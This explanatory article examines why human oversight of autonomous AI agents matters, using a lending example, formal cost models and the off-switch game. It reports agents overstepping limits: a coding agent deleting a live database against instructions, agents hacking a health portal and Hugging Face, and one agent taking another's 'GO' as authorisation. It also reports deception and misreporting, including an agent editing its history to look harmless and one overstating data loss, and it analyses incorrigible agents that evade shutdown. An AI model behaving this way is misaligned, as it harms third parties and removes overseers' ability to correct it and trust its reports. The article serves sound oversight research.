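# Why human oversight of autonomous AI agents is argued to matter: safety, legal compliance, output quality, user trust and learning from feedback

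## What it means for a person to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of AI agents includes any arrangement that lets people monitor an agent, approve or refuse its actions, interrupt it, correct it, or reverse what it did. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, policy documents around the world call for it, and companies that sell agents build approval prompts into their products. People want oversight for different reasons. A safety engineer wants a person to stop harmful actions, and a compliance officer wants to meet a legal duty. A product manager may care more about better results, user trust, or feedback that improves the next version.

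### From advice to action

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. When a chatbot produces text, a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, other software treats some of the model's output as commands, runs them, and returns the results to the model, which then selects the next command. This loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

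Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, argue for studying the whole system rather than the model alone. They divide it into four parts: the model; the "harness", the software that supplies the model with context and tools and enforces its permissions; the environment in which the agent's actions take effect; and the delegator, the person or institution whose authority the agent uses. Most oversight mechanisms are in the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), another review, treats autonomy as a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. Changing a model's permissions can turn it from an adviser into an agent.

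A consumer lender might use an agent to process loan applications. The agent assesses each application, writes to the applicant, corrects errors in the lender's records and releases payments. A system that only gave advice would give a loan officer a score, and nothing would happen to the applicant until the officer acted. With the agent, the loan goes through unless the officer intervenes. One mistake can also affect every later step. If the agent mistakes an annual bonus on a payslip for monthly pay, it may replace the income on file with the wrong figure, assess the application against that figure, send an approval letter and pay out £8,000. Each step is consistent with the one before, and an officer who reads only the letter would find nothing wrong.

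Zhu and Cai also distinguish the delegator from the person who operates the agent and from the people its actions affect. Here the lender delegates, the loan officer is the reviewer (the person who oversees the agent), and the applicant has neither role but bears the consequences. With consumer products, one person often both delegates and reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on this double role, in which someone who answers an agent's approval requests is trying to get a job done and oversee it at the same time.

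### Where a person can stand

Researchers differ on how much of this counts as oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it more narrowly in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, typically while the system runs. They regard training and good design as making oversight possible, but not as part of it. Oversight looks broader in practice. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied software developers who use agents, and much of the oversight work they describe happens before the agent starts, when developers limit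 what it may do, give it background, and draft a plan with it. A definition that includes this preparation probably suits agents better, because the permissions someone sets in advance determine which actions ever reach a person.

Oversight can begin when a person sets the agent's task and permissions. A manager at the lender might let the agent release up to £5,000 without asking, and let it correct addresses but not incomes. At this stage the manager is deciding for all future applications as a class, without seeing any single applicant or how permitted actions will combine. Zhu and Cai warn that a sequence of individually permitted steps can add up to an outcome that isn't permitted. Two payments of £4,900 on the same loan would be an example.

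A person can next approve the agent's plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, recommends previewing the intended workflow before the agent does anything consequential. The officer would see a plan to check the payslip, update the record, assess, write and pay. The officer could then notice that the agent has the wrong task, but could not catch a misread payslip, because the agent has not opened it yet. The agent may also depart from an approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, which saves time but means they miss any departure from the plan.

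Approving single actions requires a checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it continues. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the steps: the software holds the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and then proceeds or not as the reviewer chose. The trigger can be a rule the developers wrote in advance, a request from the agent when it is uncertain, or a signal from the software that coordinates several agents, for instance when costs rise or behaviour looks unusual. A rule catches only the situations its writer foresaw. Requests from the agent depend on it registering that it is unsure, so an agent that misreads a payslip with full confidence will not ask for review.

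At a checkpoint, the officer sees the exact action, "release £8,000 to this account", in more detail than from any earlier position. The officer can't see the steps that led to it unless the display includes them, and the income was altered several steps earlier. Zhu and Cai note that approval prompts can also arrive after the meaningful decision. If the checkpoint comes just before the payment but the approval letter went out an hour earlier, the officer is deciding whether the lender should go back on its promise to lend.

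Someone can instead watch the agent work and interrupt it. The watcher sees each step in order, including when the income changes, if they can keep up. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can, since agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar, discussing software that matches applicants to jobs, also questioned what a "safe state" means for a system that does not run in real time. A car can reach a safe state by pulling over, but a lender's agent that stops between sending the letter and making the payment leaves the applicant without the promised money.

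An officer who inspects the finished file and compares it with the original payslip will find the error, but only after the money has gone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* therefore recommends that agents prefer reversible actions such as drafts, dry runs and staged execution. If a letter waits in an outbox until someone has read it, that person can still stop it, so inspection again serves as a checkpoint.

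Investigation afterwards is the slowest form of oversight, but it is the only way to detect some harms. The Dagstuhl participants separated risks to an individual from aggregate risks such as discrimination over a long period. Six months of records might show that an agent turns down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than those from another, which no single refusal letter could show. Investigators should prefer the raw log to the agent's summary of its own work, because agents sometimes produce accounts that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues report.

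During a run, a person can be a *human in the loop*, whose decision the agent needs before it can complete certain actions, or a *human on the loop*, who watches the agent act by itself and can step in. The terms fit single kinds of action better than whole systems. The lender, for example, might keep an officer in the loop for payments above £5,000 and on the loop for letters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends combining checkpoints, monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. Actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse would get the closest attention, and approval requirements would loosen as an agent proves reliable.

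### Three origins of one phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues trace its present use to three traditions. In aviation, the human uses automation and must prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people interact with a system so that developers can train it on those interactions.

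Successful oversight means something different in each tradition. A pilot who monitors an autopilot for six hours and never touches the controls has done the job if the aircraft lands safely. In the weapons tradition, a good outcome is not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, so a robot that chose every target correctly without a command would still fall outside the category. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch also classed a human-on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. In machine learning, the overseer does not need to stop or authorise anything, and a correction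 that arrives a week after the event can still be a good training example.

The lender now expects the loan officer to do the work of the pilot, the commander and the annotator by catching mistakes, putting a human's authority behind payments and producing training data. It will usually provide a single approve button for all three tasks.

### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues take reducing risk as the main objective of human oversight and argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

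Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A person has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores their interventions by default. If the officer's refusal only adds a note to the file and the payment still leaves at midnight, the officer has no causal power over it.

The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to see what would reduce it. This knowledge does not have to be perfect. In the case of the misread bonus, an officer knows enough if the payslip is on screen, but not if they have only the agent's summary.

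An overseer needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and boredom can undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which so little happens that any normal person's attention would wander. That person is ineffective despite having a working stop button and good information.

Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans closed has a reason not to check too carefully. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where the same manager must pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection.

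On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the lender names an officer as the responsible person but withholds the payslip from them, the officer lacks epistemic access and so is not morally responsible for missing the error. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility is different and that its definition varies between areas of law.

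Oversight can be more or less effective, and the same measure can strengthen or weaken it. A duty to explain decisions may make a reviewer more attentive, but if only overrides require a written report, the reviewer may let a doubtful output pass to avoid writing one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the capability of the person from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on how often people must intervene, how much effort it takes, the consequences of delay and the harm a mistaken intervention could do. For example, even a capable, well-informed officer may be unable to intervene properly when 400 payments are due by five o'clock. The four conditions can also change over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs.

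### Five goals and how to test them

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may have objectives other than reducing risk, such as accuracy, trust or accountability, and they expect no inherent conflict with their four conditions. Even so, a lender that wants to know whether its oversight works must first say what it is for. The five goals call for different evidence:

- For preventing harm: did the checkpoint stop a harmful action that would otherwise have gone ahead?
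- For legal compliance: would a court accept that a person decided?
- For output quality: is the result better than the one the agent would have produced alone?
- For user trust: do people rely on the agent where it is reliable, and hold back where it is not?
- For feedback: does the agent handle the next application better because of what the reviewer did with this one?

If the officer approves the £8,000 payment after three seconds without opening the payslip, the harmful payment goes ahead just as it would have without review. The lender now has a record of who approved it and when, which may or may not persuade a court. An applicant who learns that a person checked the loan may trust the process more, without good reason. If the lender trains the agent on approvals, the training data now include a misread payslip marked as correct. An officer who spends ten minutes on the same file and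 refuses the payment prevents the harm, but adds little to quality if the applicant would have qualified for a smaller loan and nobody offers one. Quality often depends on what the reviewer brings to the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) notes that oversight lets people contribute context, preferences and expertise as well as fix errors.

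To gather such evidence, Langer and colleagues propose comparative studies, for example of different interfaces, and measures at several levels. For the AI system, they would compare performance with and without oversight, which bears directly on harm and quality. For the reviewers, they would measure knowledge, motivation, efficiency and cognitive load. They would also measure how well supporting tools detect problems, how long each intervention takes to resolve the problem and whether it followed the protocol. For the organisation, they list documentation, costs and overall indicators of success. Documentation is the natural evidence for the legal question, though a file can be complete even if the reviewer read nothing. The comparison with and without oversight is the most informative of these measures and the hardest to obtain, because the lender would have to find out what the agent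 would have done unsupervised while still preventing it from paying out the money. Their examples include no measure of whether users' trust is warranted or whether the agent learns anything, which is to be expected because their definition of oversight aims only at risk.

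## Preventing harmful actions: the argument and its premises

The safety argument for human oversight holds that a person should supervise an agent while it runs, because the agent will sometimes do harm that only a person would stop. Mitchell and colleagues give a short version of it before they go on to doubt that people can do the job. Agents can take incorrect actions with costly or irreversible consequences. People who inspect only the finished output miss many of the errors, and nobody can test for every failure beforehand, so someone has to assess the agent's actions as they happen. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

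1. Agents sometimes take harmful actions.
2. Testing cannot list all of those actions in advance.
3. Some of them are impossible to undo.
4. A person would recognise them in time to stop them.
5. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

Testing can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to handle requests that nobody has spelled out step by step. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing behaviour over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, so most companies that deploy agents can't achieve reliable coverage. The lender could check that its agent reads a thousand sample payslips correctly and still not know what it does when a payslip is missing and the records system is down. This premise is hard to dispute, but it supports less than it seems to, because a developer can block a whole class of actions without listing its members.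 For example, an agent that has no means of releasing payments won't release a harmful one, whatever steps it takes first.

The first three premises show only that something should check an agent's actions before they take effect. The case for having a person do this depends on the last two, which are also the most open to doubt. If officers don't recognise harmful payments, the lender is paying for reviews that don't stop them. If a cheaper safeguard works as well, the lender should use that instead.

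### Four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a declared freeze on changes, and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). SaaStr, the business community he founded, later counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

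Lemkin's checkpoint existed only in the agent's instructions, and the software that ran the agent's commands did not wait for his answer. If it had held the deletion until he replied, he would very probably have refused, since he wanted no changes during the freeze. Outside the freeze, he might have approved the command because he thought it would only clear test data. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explained, and SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined this.

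The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself. He lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online, much less than the "months of work" the agent said it had destroyed. Anyone deciding how carefully to review an action should therefore check, independently of the agent, whether it is reversible.

In the second case, in June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent for a routine research task on medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.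 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

As far as the published accounts show, nobody had to approve what this agent did. A checkpoint on every web request would have been impractical, because a research agent makes many requests and nearly all are harmless. But the portal had refused the agent access before the break-in. A rule that paused the agent after such a refusal would have sent a reviewer few questions, and answering them would have taken no special expertise. As it was, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two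 months after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but an independent investigation by METR (2026), a nonprofit research institute, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers,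 accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. They did all this while trying to complete the test.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff who traced it decided the evaluation could continue. Another team opened a security incident on 5 July and rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the leaders had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

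Human approval of each action would have been hopeless here. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the six days, an average of about eight a minute. They also reached the internet by getting round OpenAI's controls, and might have got round an approval prompt too. A checkpoint works only if the agent cannot or will not bypass it. In one exchange that resembled an approval step, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

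A person could have made a difference by stopping the whole run, and the best opportunity was probably 27 June. OpenAI would have lost some test results by ending the evaluation that day. The staff needed only to judge that the activity was suspicious enough to justify that loss, without foreseeing an attack on another company.

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times. In the most serious sequence that AISI's *Incident Report* describes, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer served as a working checkpoint and refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

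This checkpoint belonged to the project. AISI had not required anyone to approve the agent's contact with outsiders and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. A general security alert on 28 July led staff to activity that had begun on 25 July, and they ended all runs within an hour. A checkpoint before the agent posted publicly would have protected the maintainer from the pressure as well as the code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

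These incidents leave little doubt that agents sometimes take harmful actions, but they are a poor guide to how often. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and nine of those were among 43 runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is still unclear how far the agent treated the situation as fictional. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its public products. Only the Replit deletion happened to a customer using a product as sold.

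The incidents support the premise about testing, but they also show that tests can be a source of trouble, as they were with the Hugging Face and AISI agents. A developer who relies on tests to discover harmful actions must first contain those tests. The evidence on whether harm is irreversible is more mixed. Lemkin got his data back, and a company can replace stolen credentials. But Hugging Face could not make others forget the private data that agents had copied into a public dataset.

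### Recognition in time, and cheaper safeguards

The maintainer recognised a harmful change, while the on-call staff at OpenAI looked at signs of trouble and let the run continue. One difference is that the maintainer was judging a single proposed change to a project they looked after, whereas the staff had traces of activity by many agents and had to infer what it might lead to.

The two cases also differed in what happened if the reviewer did nothing. Malicious code stays out of an open-source project until a maintainer approves it, so an unsure maintainer can keep it out by waiting. At OpenAI, the run continued unless someone stopped it. Since the incident, OpenAI has required staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt more harmless runs, but should also stop more harmful ones. Experiments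 are needed to measure how often reviewers catch the harmful actions they review, because two cases are too few to show it.

The premise that no easier safeguard works as well looks weak in the Replit case. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With separate databases, an agent working on a test copy cannot destroy the live one, even if its user is not paying attention.

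OpenAI reports something similar about Hugging Face. It later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which automatically reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from the company itself, and the monitoring estimate is for the system as of late August, when OpenAI already knew what to look for. The security team would also still have had to act on the alert.

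The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers lack strong enough incentives to adopt them. Its companion report on agents lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing risk. Others include interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

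Taken literally, the fifth premise is therefore false for many actions. A weaker, more plausible version is that some actions still carry enough risk to justify a person's time once the low-effort safeguards are in place. This leaves open whether an automated check could review those actions instead.

### When a review pays for itself

To find those actions, a lender can compare the expected cost of an agent's action with and without review. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and B the value of a harmless one. Without review, the action is worth on average

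(1 − p) × B − p × L.

A review costs c. The reviewer stops a share d of harmful actions (the catch rate) and wrongly refuses a share f of harmless ones (the false-stop rate). With review, the action is worth

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × B − p × (1 − d) × L − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays when

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.**

The left side is the loss the reviewer is expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the value of the good actions the reviewer refuses by mistake.

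Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a review costs $2, the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions, and a harmless action is worth $50. The right side is then $2 plus just under 50 cents, or about $2.50. The table compares a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions with one who catches 13.6%.

| Loss from a harmful action | Expected saving at d = 0.8 | Expected saving at d = 0.136 | Cost of reviewing |
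|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8.00 | $1.36 | about $2.50 |
| $50,000 | $40.00 | $6.80 | about $2.50 |

The good reviewer is worth paying for when the potential loss is above about $3,100, and the poor one when it is above about $18,400. A potential loss of $10,000 therefore justifies only the good reviewer, while $50,000 justifies either. So the premise that a person would recognise the harm doesn't need to be true of most harmful actions. A reviewer who misses six out of seven can still be worth paying for if the one they catch would have cost enough.

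Cheaper safeguards reduce the value of review by lowering p. If a simple block stops nine in ten harmful actions before they reach the reviewer, p falls to 0.0001. When a harmful action costs $10,000, the good reviewer then saves only 80 cents per action reviewed, well below the $2.50 cost of review. At $50,000 the saving is $4, so review is still worth its cost. An organisation should therefore install the cheap safeguards first and calculate the value of review on the risk that remains.

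The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Nobody knows p well, for the same reason that testing cannot list every failure. The catch rate also depends on the agent. An agent that edits its own history to look harmless, as the one in AISI's test did, will lower the catch rate for the actions that matter most. An operator may also count only its own losses. OpenAI's evaluation put Hugging Face's systems at risk, and leaving out that risk would have understated the value of stopping the run. For the lender, L has to include the harm a wrong decision does to the applicant.

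### Where checkpoints should go

If an action is easy to reverse, L is roughly the cost of reversing it. Restoring an address that the agent changed by mistake might take a clerk a few minutes. If that happens once in a thousand changes, no realistic reviewer would prevent enough loss to justify $2.50 per review. A payment to a stranger's account, however, might never be recovered. The number of actions doesn't appear in the rule, because more actions multiply the savings and the costs of review equally. Even if the agent corrects fifty addresses for every payment it makes, the corrections still aren't worth reviewing.

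Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who connect their own software to its models. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. The paper gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

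That figure has several limits. Claude itself classified each call from its context, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and could not see how single calls combined into longer sequences. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes. The figure would probably be higher for a lender's agent that sends letters and moves money.

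The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can also be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and these occurred at random, about 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one.

Still, if only a small share of actions are irreversible, reviewing just those is much cheaper. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, of which 80 are irreversible with $10,000 at stake, while a mistake in any of the others costs $100 to fix. With the good reviewer and the other figures unchanged, checking only the 80 costs about $200 and saves $640 on average. Checking all 10,000 costs about $25,000 and saves about $1,430. If the volume of requests also tires the reviewer until the catch rate drops to 13.6%, the saving on the 80 important actions falls from $640 to about $109. Anthropic also argues against rules that require people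 to approve every action, because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the figures above support it.

Reversibility can't be the only test, however. The agent that opened the Medicare files destroyed nothing, and reading usually leaves a system unchanged, but the owner cannot take back what someone has read. In Anthropic's data, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk, among the highest of any group of actions. A lender that treated only deletions and payments as dangerous would let its agent read every applicant's bank statements unchecked. Stakes can also build up over several actions, as with the two £4,900 payments, so the lender should apply its £5,000 threshold to the whole loan.

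For the lender's agent, this means checkpoints before it sends the approval letter and before it makes the payment, but none for address corrections or drafts. A change to the income on file is easy to reverse, so it has no checkpoint either, and the officer has to catch a misread payslip when reviewing the letter.

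## Why an agent unsure of what people want should accept being stopped

When the lender's agent misread a payslip, it had the right aim but got a fact wrong. An agent can also do harm by pursuing the wrong aim, even if it reads every document correctly. Suppose the lender tells its agent to complete as many loans a week as it can, and the agent starts approving people who can barely afford the repayments. The agent is succeeding by its own measure, and greater accuracy would only make it better at pursuing the wrong aim. An officer who refuses one of these loans prevents a loss, and the refusal is also evidence that the lender wants something other than volume.

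A second safety argument for human oversight rests on that evidence. If an agent's objective may be wrong, a person's decision whether to stop it gives it information it lacks. An agent built to serve people therefore has a reason to let them stop it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put this argument into a small mathematical model. A person and a robot share one goal, which is to do what is good for the person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, positive if the person would want it and negative if not. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

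1. It acts at once, bypassing the person, which yields U. Disabling the off switch counts as this option.
2. It switches itself off, which yields 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A robot that decides alone should act if the expected value of U, written E[U], is positive, and otherwise switch itself off. Deciding alone is therefore worth max(E[U], 0). If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

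Suppose an applicant asks the lender for the money today, before a routine check has cleared. The agent isn't sure whether the lender cares more about speed or the check, but it gives speed a probability of 0.7. Paying now is worth +10 if speed matters more and −20 if the check does, so paying without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the agent first asks an officer who knows the lender's priorities, the payment goes ahead only if speed matters more, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Asking is worth 6 more because the officer prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

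The result holds only if the officer's answer depends on U. If the officer approved half of all requests at random, asking would be worth only 0.5, less than paying immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning, which might also switch a robot off but gives it no information about what anyone wants.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real officers fall somewhere between perfect and random. If the officer gives the wrong answer with probability e in either direction, the good payment goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Asking is then worth

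7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e.

That stays above 1 until e reaches 6/13, or about 0.46, so an officer barely better than a coin toss is still worth asking. Asking can tolerate such a high error rate because the agent is so unsure. If it gave the good case a probability of 0.95, paying without asking would be worth 8.5 and asking would be worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so an error rate of 10% would make asking the worse choice.

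Missing a bad payment and stopping a good one also have different effects. If a reviewer catches a fraction d of bad payments and wrongly stops a fraction f of good ones, asking beats paying without asking when 6d > 7f. This is the earlier rule for when a review pays for itself, with the cost of review set to zero, applied to the agent's decision to respect a checkpoint instead of the lender's decision to install one. A reviewer who misses 86% of bad payments but never stops a good one still makes asking worth about 1.8, before the cost of review. If the same reviewer also stopped more than 12% of good payments, the agent would do better to pay without asking.

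Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term, which grows with the robot's uncertainty, is what the robot gains because people don't overrule it at random. The second term is what it would lose if they did. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

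The formula also implies that there are some people a robot should not defer to. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. The argument therefore supports oversight by someone who knows how valuable the action is, and a random employee with a stop button may not know that.

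### Agents that are sure, and agents that are wrong

An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring. If the lender's agent is sure that the payment is worth 10, asking a perfect officer also yields 10, and asking one who errs 1% of the time yields 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent should defer only to a perfectly rational person. They propose building agents that are uncertain about their objectives, but too much doubt would make the lender's agent send the officer every address correction. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

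The agent's uncertainty may also be temporary. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, describes a dispute over this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, and the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the game. MIRI objects that an uncertain agent could observe people until it had learned all it could about their wishes, and would then have no reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* similarly concedes that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

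An agent that ignores people is dangerous if it has stopped learning and is mistaken about what they want, though it might do no harm if it had learned their wishes perfectly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this danger can arise even while the agent is still uncertain. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of models that includes the off-switch game. In the paper's example, an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky option has and can advise the agent. But in one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the faulty agent values the −50 outcome at +54. It doesn't know which outcome it faces, but it values both above the safe option, so no advice can change its choice.

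Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent also expects to gain by ignoring it. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, its expected value is negative whatever the person does. If the programmers instead force the agent to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe option and shut down an agent that disobeys, which raises the game's expected value to 0.9.

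Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong. A checkpoint in the harness follows the same principle. But when Carey gives the faulty agent a route that avoids the point where it can be shut down, the agent takes it. The module therefore also needs the agent to have no incentive to avoid it.

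Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, find another gap when the game lasts more than one round. Suppose the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left, so it does better by idling for a round and then proposing the second than by shutting down. They fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the run. If the person still says "shut down", the robot can infer that none of its other actions is worth staying on for. The lender could do the same by giving its officer separate buttons for refusing a payment and stopping the agent.

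### When the agent knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that would delete some files for its user. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

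| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code would give her an average payoff of -1. A user on version 2.0 should agree, because her average payoff would be 2. Always asking gives an average payoff of 1 across both versions. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the user can then infer from a request that the code is modern. In this example, the assistant should therefore act without asking half the time, even though it shares the user's goal and she is perfectly rational.

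If the assistant instead told her which code it has, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI able to pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by leaving every decision to the person. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, letting the user see her full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both.

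More deference therefore doesn't always lead to better results. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, so the highest-scoring behaviour isn't always desirable. They also leave open how often their counterintuitive cases occur in practice.

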